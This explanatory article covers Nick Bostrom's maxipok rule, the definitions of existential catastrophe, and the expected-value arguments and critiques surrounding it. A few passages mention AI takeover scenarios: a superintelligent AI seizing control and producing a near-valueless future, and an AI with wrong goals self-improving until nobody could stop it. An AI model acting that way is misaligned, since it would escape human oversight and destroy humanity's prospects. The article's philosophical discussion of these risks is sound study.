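# Maxipok: Nick Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome

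## What the rule says and what counts as an OK outcome

Maxipok, short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome", is a rule of thumb for people who want to do as much good as they can for humanity as a whole. Those who follow it choose whatever action most raises the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, introduced the rule in 2002 and gave it its best-known form in 2013.

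An existential catastrophe happens if intelligent life that began on Earth dies out prematurely, or if something drastically and permanently destroys its potential for desirable development. An existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. People concerned with these risks are often longtermists, who think effects on the long-term future are a main consideration, or the main one, in what we should do now. Longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For instance, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives saved.

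In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom states the rule as "Maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'" and defines an OK outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". He gave the same rule in *Existential Risks* (2002), using the terms "okay outcome" and "existential disaster". In 2002 he also called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that accepts any result above some standard of good enough. That phrase, which is absent from the 2013 paper, describes only half of the rule, because every outcome that meets the standard is equally acceptable but the agent still maximizes the chance of meeting it. The 2013 paper also explicitly restricts the rule to "impersonal" moral action, where the agent counts the lives of possible future people as well as those of people who already exist.

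The definition of existential risk changed too. The 2002 version covered anything that would "annihilate" Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The 2013 version specified that the extinction had to be "premature" and the potential had to be for "desirable" development. The word "premature" matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point, if only in the heat death of the universe. If extinction at any date were a catastrophe, the probability of an OK outcome would be zero whatever anyone did.

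### How the rule ranks actions

An agent who applies maxipok first sorts every possible future into one of two groups, OK or not OK. For each available action, the agent then adds up the probabilities of all the OK futures and picks the action with the highest total. In symbols, the score of an action *a* is

P(OK | *a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*), summed over every OK outcome *o*.

Value enters only in the sorting. After that, the agent works with probabilities alone.

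Suppose a foundation can keep its money or fund one of three projects: vaccine research, refuges where a few people could survive a disaster, or a reform of political institutions. The probabilities below, in percent, are invented.

| Future | OK? | No grant | Vaccines | Refuges | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | 10 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Permanent stagnation | No | 5 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
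| Wealthy world without conscious beings | No | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mediocre lasting civilization | Yes | 50 | 52 | 50 | 30 |
| Near-best civilization | Yes | 30 | 31 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total probability of OK** | | **80** | **83** | **80** | **80** |

Vaccines are the best option under maxipok. The refuges cut the risk of extinction by more than half but don't raise the probability of an OK outcome, because in this example the survivors never rebuild, and permanent stagnation is not OK. The reform doesn't raise it either. It shifts twenty percentage points of probability from a mediocre civilization to a near-best one, but both count as OK, and maxipok ignores differences between OK outcomes. Critics attack this feature of the rule most.

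Bostrom takes the probability of a risk to be roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would give it on the evidence now available. In this sense, a cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Bostrom likewise counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although we now know it could not have. An action can therefore be right under maxipok even if the danger it guarded against turns out never to have existed.

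This use of probability separates maxipok from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejects maximin because nobody can bring existential risk down to zero. At any moment the front of a vacuum phase transition, a change in the physical state of empty space that began in some remote galaxy a billion years ago, might arrive and destroy us. The worst case is thus imminent extinction whatever we do, and maximin can separate actions only by how much good they do on that assumption. It follows, Bostrom writes, that we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which he finds tempting but implausible. In the table, extinction keeps some probability in every column, so the three points that the vaccines gain would count for nothing under maximin. (John Rawls used the same word for a principle about the worst-off classes in society, and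 Bostrom notes that this argument does not necessarily affect it.)

### Four classes of existential catastrophe

Bostrom divides the futures that are "not OK" into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. All four depend on the idea of technological maturity, which means having capabilities that give a civilization close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, modify human biology and build artificial minds. It need not have done so, as long as it could develop and use these technologies quickly and easily if it chose. In 2002, Bostrom's scheme instead used "posthumanity", a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. The newer milestone is defined by what a civilization can do, whatever kind of beings live in it.

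Human extinction means extinction before technological maturity. "Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, so it would still include descendants who had evolved or engineered themselves into another species. Bostrom puts every premature extinction in this class, including any that some theories of value would rate as fairly benign.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse and not recover, though anyone who predicts this would need to explain why the survivors would fail to rebuild. Progress might level off, perhaps because a stable global regime blocks new technology. Or collapse and recovery might alternate for a very long time. Bostrom finds this last scenario hard to construct because it needs a cause strong enough to bring down global civilization every time without ever killing everyone.

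This class has some odd implications. A peaceful and contented world that stayed near today's technology until the sun made Earth uninhabitable would not be OK. The philosopher Toby Ord accepts this in *The Precipice* (2020) and defends it with an analogy, quoted in a post for Convergence Analysis that compares definitions of existential risk. Parents who choose not to educate their child cause no immediate suffering, but they may have locked in a catastrophic long-term outcome for the child. The analogy is persuasive only to those who already think that humanity is now in a kind of childhood, with most of its possible achievements still ahead.

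A flawed realization occurs when humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In Bostrom's example of a wealthy world without conscious beings, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but the machines have no experiences. Minds might also exist in vast numbers but be far less happy than they could have been. Bostrom calls such cases unconsummated realization. In the other variety, ephemeral realization, humanity at first uses mature technology for good ends, but the way it attained that technology dooms the good state to decay. For example, humanity might splinter into competing factions that burn up cosmic resources in a race to colonize space.

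In subsequent ruination, by contrast, the initial setup is good, but later events permanently ruin it. Bostrom includes the class for completeness but thinks we need not worry about it in practice, since all we can do now about the time after maturity is help humanity arrive there in good order. He also suspects it is unlikely, because a disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilization with many self-sustaining colonies, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee trouble. If humanity dies out from hard physical limits after realizing a reasonably large part of its potential, Bostrom counts that as a success.

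In 2002 Bostrom called the corresponding classes bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and they do not match the later ones exactly. He classed the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary competition as a whimper, a good beginning that decays, and called it a weighty concern for long-term strategy. In 2013 he placed such competition under flawed realization, which helps to explain how he could dismiss subsequent ruination as a practical worry.

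Extinction is only one way to miss an OK outcome. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, a critique of maxipok, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) say that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. If a superintelligent AI took control and created a future of almost no value, that would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI conserved *Homo sapiens* much as we conserve giant pandas.

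### Where the line falls

Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw later, and "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the value otherwise attainable can be realized. A future must meet both conditions to count as flawed realization. A bad state from which people can still recover does not qualify, and neither does a permanently imperfect one that realizes much of the attainable value. A mediocre but lasting civilization therefore normally counts as an OK outcome.

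Whether humanity has died out, or has permanently stopped short of maturity, is a question of fact. Bostrom accepts that the other two classes require a value judgment, and such judgments can greatly change which outcomes count as OK. His 2002 paper considers what follows if much of a posthuman future's desirability depends on people alive today living to see it. Without a breakthrough in life extension or preservation, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would then be an existential disaster, because it would come too late for nearly all of them. Bostrom left open whether to accept the premise.

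Nearly everyone would call it a dismal failure if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers went unused. Where people disagree about whether an outcome is OK, Bostrom proposes treating uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts. He imagines a reliable genie that grants humanity any one wish for its future. Even if we all agreed on the wish, we would run an existential risk, because the future we chose might be dismally flawed even though it looked to us like the best one possible.

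None of this sets a numerical threshold. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord deliberately leaves "the thresholds vague" and requires only that the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains. Greaves compares four ways to define existential catastrophe: extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. She finds the first too narrow because it excludes permanent totalitarian rule and collapse without recovery. The last, Bostrom's definition, depends on what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future still possible, hardly anything destroys it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1 percent chance of falling and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible under that dictatorship, but the takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe.

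Greaves concludes that talk of potential, properly understood, comes down to expected value. Let E be the expected value of the future on present evidence, E_C its expected value if event C happens, and E_X its expected value if humanity goes immediately but painlessly extinct. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E_C > α(E − E_X),

where α is "a large fraction". Greaves suggests that one might set α at 90 percent but that 50 percent would also be reasonable. She regards the vagueness as a merit, since the concept is just as vague. She also adds that the loss must be permanent, and that E_C must reflect what the event would bring about, so that merely discovering an existing catastrophe does not count as a second one.

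Because maxipok sorts all futures into two groups, this vagueness can change which grant it recommends. In the foundation example, if the near-best civilization is worth 100, the mediocre one 40 and the other three futures nothing, settling permanently for mediocrity loses 60 percent of the near-best future's value. If a future is OK unless it loses at least 90 percent, the mediocre civilization is OK and the foundation funds vaccines. If the threshold is a 50 percent loss, the mediocre civilization is not OK, the totals become 30, 31, 30 and 50, and the foundation funds the reform. Greaves's formula instead measures the loss against the expected value of the future, which is 50 without a grant. Settling for 40 then loses only a fifth, so the mediocre civilization is OK at either threshold. Bostrom's phrase about "a small part" of attainable value suggests that 40 percent would be OK, but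 he does not give a threshold.

Another mismatch is that Greaves defines catastrophic *events*, while maxipok classifies whole *outcomes*. If the dictatorship falls against the odds and a splendid civilization follows, Greaves would say that an existential catastrophe occurred, followed by an equally large stroke of good luck. On a literal reading of maxipok, that future is not OK, however well it ends, because it includes an existential catastrophe. Defining catastrophe by the value actually lost avoids this result and suits the rule better, but then nobody living under the dictatorship could be certain whether a catastrophe had occurred.

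Because of the demand for permanence, an outcome can also count as OK even if it includes terrible suffering. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century who all live in torment, and life returns to normal after 2200. The harm could equal that of extinction, but humanity's later prospects survive, so the outcome is OK under Bostrom's definition. Greaves thinks the case is unrealistic and is willing to exclude it from the definition.

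### A rule of thumb for impersonal altruism

Bostrom calls maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", not an absolute principle, since there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. It applies when someone acts from impersonal concern for humankind, so it doesn't cover how a parent should weigh a child's needs against the world's. Maxipok is useful for setting priorities. Bostrom argues that unrestricted altruism is scarce and that people tend to use it on projects that feel good and achieve little. In 2002 he thought people were especially likely to neglect existential risk, because reducing it is an abstract goal and working on it gives donors little emotional reward.

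Critics often address a stronger version of the rule. The abstract of *Beyond Existential Risk* presents maxipok as the principle that reducing existential risk should be the "sole priority" of altruists who are impartial about time. When a summary of the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Against Maxipok* (2026), one commenter objected that a heuristic cannot be false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers, compared with other heuristics the same people might have adopted. The commenter used the name "strong maxipok" for a claim that can be false, namely that practically all impartial consequentialists should take the rule as their guiding principle.

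The distinction is sound, but Bostrom is still open to criticism because, as the commenter concedes, he sometimes supports the strong version. Just before stating the rule in 2013, he says that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" whenever we act from impersonal concern. That is a claim, not a heuristic, and its truth depends on how much value an existential catastrophe would destroy.

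## Why reducing existential risk is said to outweigh other goods

The argument usually starts from a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 and Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit considers three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater. He reasons that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization's whole possible history were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second, and the war that kills everyone would prevent the rest.

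Bostrom turns this comparison into an expected-value argument, which has roughly five steps.

1. People's lives usually have significant positive value, and this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. A life of a given length and quality counts the same whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person exists yet.
3. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, an enormous number of lives may follow.
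4. An existential catastrophe would therefore destroy far more expected value than any ordinary disaster.
5. Some actions lower the probability of such a catastrophe, and even a minute reduction outweighs the ordinary good that the same effort could do.

The first two steps are moral assumptions, which Bostrom makes for simplicity and thinks one could relax. The third and fifth steps depend on facts about the future and about what people today can change.

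### Safety before speed

On their own, the moral assumptions seem to favor settling space quickly. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10^13 stars, and assumed that advanced technology could draw 10^42 computer operations per second from each. If a human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, those stars could run 10^38 minds at once. About 10^38 potential lives are then lost with each century of delay, or some 10^29 every second. Even if only biological people are counted, at ten billion per star, the loss exceeds ten trillion potential lives a second.

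Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, because a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while a catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could realistically affect lasts years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

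A simple model reproduces the figure. Suppose a settled universe yields value at a steady rate for T years, and humanity has probability p of getting there. Raising p by 0.01 at the price of a delay of d years breaks even when

(p + 0.01)(T − d) = pT, so that d = 0.01T/(p + 0.01).

Since p + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, d is at least 0.01T, or 10 million years if T is a billion years. Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarians can replace the instruction to maximize expected utility with "Minimize existential risk!"

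The same paper shows how much this ranking owes to the impersonal perspective. For someone who counts only people alive today, extinction in 2003 would have cost six billion people about 40 years each. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He also thinks it unwarranted to give less than about a 1 percent chance to some people now alive surviving to enjoy the benefits of space settlement. If they might, speed matters as well, because those who die of old age miss the benefits just as victims of a catastrophe would. (He returned to this trade-off in 2026, in an analysis of AI.)

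### The arithmetic of 2013

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom begins with a deliberately modest future without space settlement or digital minds. One billion people living on Earth for a billion years makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is therefore worth 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8).

He then considers minds that run on computers across the reachable universe, which he estimates could have at least 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 ordinary lifetimes. Giving this estimate only a 1 percent chance of being correct leaves 10^50 expected lives. Reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, should therefore be worth 10^30 lives. The journal version, however, values it at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which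 is 10^20. A reader asked about the gap in the Effective Altruism Forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and a reply confirmed the figure of 10^30. Bostrom had understated his result by a factor of ten billion, so the correction does not weaken his conclusion.

The size of the future matters less than it may appear. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, estimated a far smaller expected total, about 10^30 lives, but this is still more than a billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived. A more serious problem is that Bostrom treats 10^16 lives as a minimum for the *expected* loss, when it is the number the Earth could support over a billion years if nothing went wrong. He is right only if humanity, having avoided catastrophe now, will probably keep avoiding it, or if the chance of a much larger future in space makes up the difference.

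### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad examines this problem in *High risk, low reward*. He grants the moral assumptions and asks what follows if existential risk is as high as many people who worry about it believe. In his simplest model, each century of human existence is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

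*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20 percent, the whole future is worth only 4*v*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk, while leaving later centuries as they were, gains *fv*, whatever the level of risk. Removing all of this century's risk therefore gains *v*, which raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 5*v*. The gain doesn't depend on *r* because it is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, *fr*, multiplied by the value of surviving it, *v*/*r*.

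More generous assumptions add little to the value of reducing risk while risk stays at 20 percent per century. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk gains 4.5*v*, whereas the same cut would gain almost 50,000*v* if the risk were 0.2 percent. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk of every future century by 10 percent from the 20 percent level gains five-ninths of *v*. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a parallel result about behavior, using an economic model in which extinction risk makes societies more impatient, so a greater danger leaves them with less incentive to prevent it. The paper treats this as a reason for binding international agreements.

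Defenders of Bostrom's argument can reply that the risk won't stay at 20 percent. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase. Suppose risk falls to 0.1 percent per century once this century ends. If humanity survives this century, the later centuries are worth 999*v*, and this one adds *v*. Removing this century's 20 percent risk therefore gains 0.2 × 1,000*v* = 200*v*, compared with only *v* if the risk in later centuries stays at 20 percent.

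The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. The table shows Thorstad's calculation of the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10 percent, assuming a 20 percent risk in each dangerous century.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

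Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán has since extended the model to more complicated paths of risk and value.

### Will the risk fall?

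Bostrom wrote in 2013 that to know what we gain by reducing today's existential risks, we must estimate the chance of ruin after technological maturity. He expects that chance to be low, partly because a mature civilization would have space colonies and superintelligent advisers. He adds that if a mature civilization needs global coordination to survive, one that has avoided a flawed realization must be able to coordinate. The main remaining threat might come from outside, such as from hostile extraterrestrials.

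These are reasons to expect safety at maturity, but the table shows that humanity would also have to reach maturity soon. Thorstad considers three ways the danger might end early and doubts them all. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts too thin to support a large fall in risk. Greater unity, for example, would have a limited effect, because a country with 5 percent of the world's people already bears a twentieth of the stakes. A united humanity would therefore have at most twenty times that country's reason to act.

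Economic growth might also make people safer. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until existential risk falls toward zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the risks that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them toward it. The model also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, which they may not do. Settling space would protect humanity mainly against natural disasters. Ord estimates the existential risk from these at one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A pandemic engineered to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

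Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage the risks. This is a large gap because Bostrom relies heavily on superintelligence to explain why civilization would later be safe.

The argument also doesn't require confidence that risk will fall. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that risk drops after this century to one in ten million per century, which would let humanity last about a billion years on average. That possibility alone makes removing this century's 20 percent risk worth about 20,000*v*. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a related point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving a full billion years. Thorstad's objections show that nobody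 should count on lasting safety, but not that its probability is negligible. Someone could still think that 1 percent is too high for safety this extreme.

### Three alleged mistakes in the estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that Bostrom's cut of 10^-8 makes sense only as a cut in *cumulative* risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about two in a million every century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than pessimists think it is now. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to the paper, gives an example in which a 0.001 percent chance of extinction per thousand years leaves only about a 0.0045 percent chance of surviving a billion years. The objection is strong if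 risk stays constant. If risk falls steeply after a short dangerous period, a small cut now raises the chance of a long future by nearly the same amount.

The second alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the other ways humanity might end. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks by 1 percent. On their most favorable model, this would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, or to between $250 and $1,000 if the money lowers biological risk only in this century. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

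His third complaint is that these estimates assume the future will hold as many people as it could support. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, which is hundreds of thousands of times fewer than 10^16. But assuming that fertility will stay fixed for millennia is bold too, and the projection doesn't cover digital minds, which account for Bostrom's figure of 10^52.

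### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Even if all the estimates are right, many people will refuse to let a billion people die for a 10^-20 cut in risk. Bostrom writes only that "one might" argue for such a trade, and concedes in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value.

Bostrom (2009) illustrates the problem with a story in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger asks for the wallet of Pascal, who maximizes expected utility and puts no upper limit on utility. In the version retold in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. If Pascal thinks the offer has one chance in ten quadrillion of being genuine, it is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so he should hand over the wallet. If he thought the chance was lower, the mugger could make up for it by promising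 more days.

Work on existential risk need not be like this. Bostrom cites typical estimates that put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent, which is far from tiny. One person's contribution may have only a tiny chance of making the difference, but the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* points out that the same is true of voting. This defense works for a large common effort against a substantial risk, but it is much weaker for the 10^-20 example, where the whole case depends on multiplying a minute probability by an immense number.

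A critic quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) says that such sums give a false sense of precision. Bostrom accepts that nobody can assign rigorous probabilities to the most speculative risks, but replies that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. That is true of the risks themselves, but it's harder to defend a claim to have reduced one by 10^-20, because nobody could tell such a reduction from an equally small increase. Bostrom's own paper illustrates this difficulty, since he thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change existential risk, up or down, by enough to outweigh the lives saved. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends bounding both the probability and the impact before trusting such numbers, and looking for other hypotheses whose expected stakes are as large.

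Some philosophers would abandon expected value instead. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* defends a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. If the worst outcomes are long futures full of misery, this may count against prolonging humanity's existence rather than support maxipok. The problem of tiny probabilities is also hard to avoid. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that any sure good is worth giving up for a minute chance of something vast enough. They show that reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles and rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any finite payoff. But the alternative is timidity, which permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

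### Support from outside utilitarianism

Bostrom also offers reasons that don't depend on adding up future lives. The philosopher Robert Adams sees humanity's future as a shared project, including the search for knowledge, the pursuit of a more just society and people's hopes for their grandchildren. An existential catastrophe would end that project or drastically limit it. It would also frustrate many strong preferences, and people may owe it to their ancestors to pass on what they inherited. If most of the world's population would support prevention after careful deliberation, democratic principles favor it too. Bostrom also argues that if we have a reason to prevent disasters that kill a few people, and a stronger one to prevent those that kill many, we presumably have a still stronger reason to prevent one that would kill everybody.

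These reasons make existential risk important on many moral views, but most of the reasons don't make it the dominant consideration. Bostrom acknowledges that its priority may vary substantially between moral theories. He cites James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, provided it isn't too soon.

Bostrom's remaining argument starts from uncertainty about values. People may not yet know what a great success for humanity would look like, so they should preserve their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. This requires more than avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom wants future people to have both great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely", but a civilization could survive for a very long time with the powers alone.

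## Whether the rule can ignore how good an OK future is

Maxipok assigns no value to making a civilization wiser if it already counts as OK. Beckstead (2013) objected in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that Bostrom's case for the rule does not justify ignoring such improvements. If the future may be enormous, any permanent improvement to it matters enormously, and preventing an existential catastrophe is only one way to improve it.

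Curing a child's blindness helps the child straight away. It may also speed up economic development very slightly, and it may change the course civilization takes from then on, which Beckstead calls a trajectory change. Bostrom argued that immediate benefits and faster development matter less than existential risk, and Beckstead finds those arguments plausible. But Bostrom did not compare existential risk with other trajectory changes.

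Some events clearly set a lasting course. The US Constitution could easily have been a different document and is now hard to change, whereas someone else would have invented the light bulb later if Edison hadn't. Beckstead suggests that the social norms, values, political systems and perhaps some technologies of the far future may also depend on what happens now. Later generations can usually fix the problems we leave them, but people whose values have changed may see nothing to fix, and a bad standard may become so entrenched that replacing it costs too much. He grants that preventing extinction would be far better than making the future one millionth better. But where effort does the most good also depends on how many people already work on each problem and how easily they can make progress.

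Beckstead printed Bostrom's reply beneath the post. Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, but that this eventually leaves only "do what is best", which he called "perfect sterility". He pointed out that permanent lock-in to a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so maxipok covers many trajectory changes. He conceded that the concept is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good, but suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track", getting ever closer to the best possible course. Beckstead answered that the size of the future can't establish the priority of existential risk unless we are highly confident of this convergence.

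Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, defended the rule in the comments. He argued that maxipok rests on practical features of real risks as well as on the size of the future, and that these risks have thresholds. Extinction is one, as in Parfit's comparison of the two wars, and an AI with the wrong goals might cross another by rapidly improving itself until nobody could stop it. Beckstead accepted that such thresholds may exist, but thought that there could also be a decentralized world of markets and democracies, where more gradual changes could matter. Yudkowsky's examples show that crossing certain thresholds would be disastrous, but not that all the futures in which they aren't crossed are about equally good.

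### A permanent loss of 5 percent

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi give a formula that separates the two ways of improving the future. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the agent wastes the time or money. *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The gain from *x* is then

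(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

An action's value can be split into its existential impact, which is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and its trajectory impact, which is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok counts only existential impact.

To show that the rule can do harm, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. If the future without the government is worth 1 when humanity survives, and there are no other existential risks, the impact is

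(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Maxipok recommends the government anyway. That recommendation would be correct if the government removed more than five percentage points of risk, because the gain in survival would then outweigh the loss in quality. If there were also a 20 percent chance of some other catastrophe, removing more than four points would be enough, because the loss in quality matters only if humanity survives.

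A defender could also object that a government with that much control might become a permanent tyranny bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. If the chance of this exceeded 1 percent, maxipok would reject the government too. The example assumes a loss that is certain, permanent and modest, so how much it counts against maxipok depends on whether real choices involve losses or gains of that kind.

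### Dichotomy

Maxipok would be safer to follow if futures only somewhat worse than the best were very unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi regard a claim of this sort, which they call Dichotomy, as the main defence of the rule. Dichotomy holds that possible futures cluster either near zero value or at one very high value, with little probability in between, and that nothing we do can move them out of these clusters. Here, value means the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the universe.

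If Dichotomy is true, the main thing an agent can do is shift probability from the low cluster to the high one, as maxipok recommends. The argument also assumes that people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. MacAskill and Assadi don't dispute either assumption. Under these conditions, any action whose overall impact is close to the greatest possible must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. They use this as their precise version of maxipok, and restrict it to the decisions with the highest long-term stakes.

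The less risk people can remove, the narrower the high cluster has to be. If every OK future had between 90 and 100 percent of the best possible value, it would be natural to call them all near-best, but the world government would still be a mistake, because its 5 percent loss of value would outweigh a one-percentage-point cut in risk.

### Convergence on a near-best society

Bostrom's remark about the optimal track suggests one reason to believe Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi take it to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90 percent. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

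Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who rules the whole world securely. How such a world turns out depends mostly on what the dictator wants. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Without a dictator, people could still misunderstand morality, ignore it or find that earlier decisions prevent them from acting on it. Cultural evolution might push every society toward the same form, but people who understood those pressures could probably coordinate to resist them.

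An argument from economics supports convergence. Suppose a person's utility is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on moral goods. If *f* flattens out as spending rises while *g* keeps growing at a roughly constant rate, a person who is rich enough will spend nearly every additional dollar on moral goods. People with even a weak preference for doing good would then use most of the cosmos for moral goods.

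MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't have diminishing returns to wealth either, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. Competition has a similar effect, because one person's desire to be the richest is satisfied once they are, but many people competing to be the richest can use any amount of wealth. People who do spend on moral goods may be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to a favored god.

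In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a commenter named Simon argued that moral motives might still produce agreement. People who want to do what is right, but are unsure what that is, could pool their information and converge on similar beliefs. This wouldn't work if one person simply wanted to help chickens and another wanted to help cows, since no information would settle their dispute. The standard theorems about such agreement also assume that people have the same prior probabilities, which is doubtful for moral theories.

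Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that longtermists describe the path to a good future as too narrow, and underestimate how markets and democratic government have helped liberal societies get past predicted crises. If they are right, many starting points might lead to a good future. But people would also have a reason to protect liberal institutions, and some of the benefit of doing so might come from improving OK futures rather than preventing catastrophe.

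### An upper limit on value

Another defence of maxipok is that a near-best future is fairly easy to achieve. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with great freedom, little suffering and a restored natural world. By common sense, this future is worth a large fraction of the best possible one. Hardly anyone would give it up for a 0.1 percent chance of something better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction.

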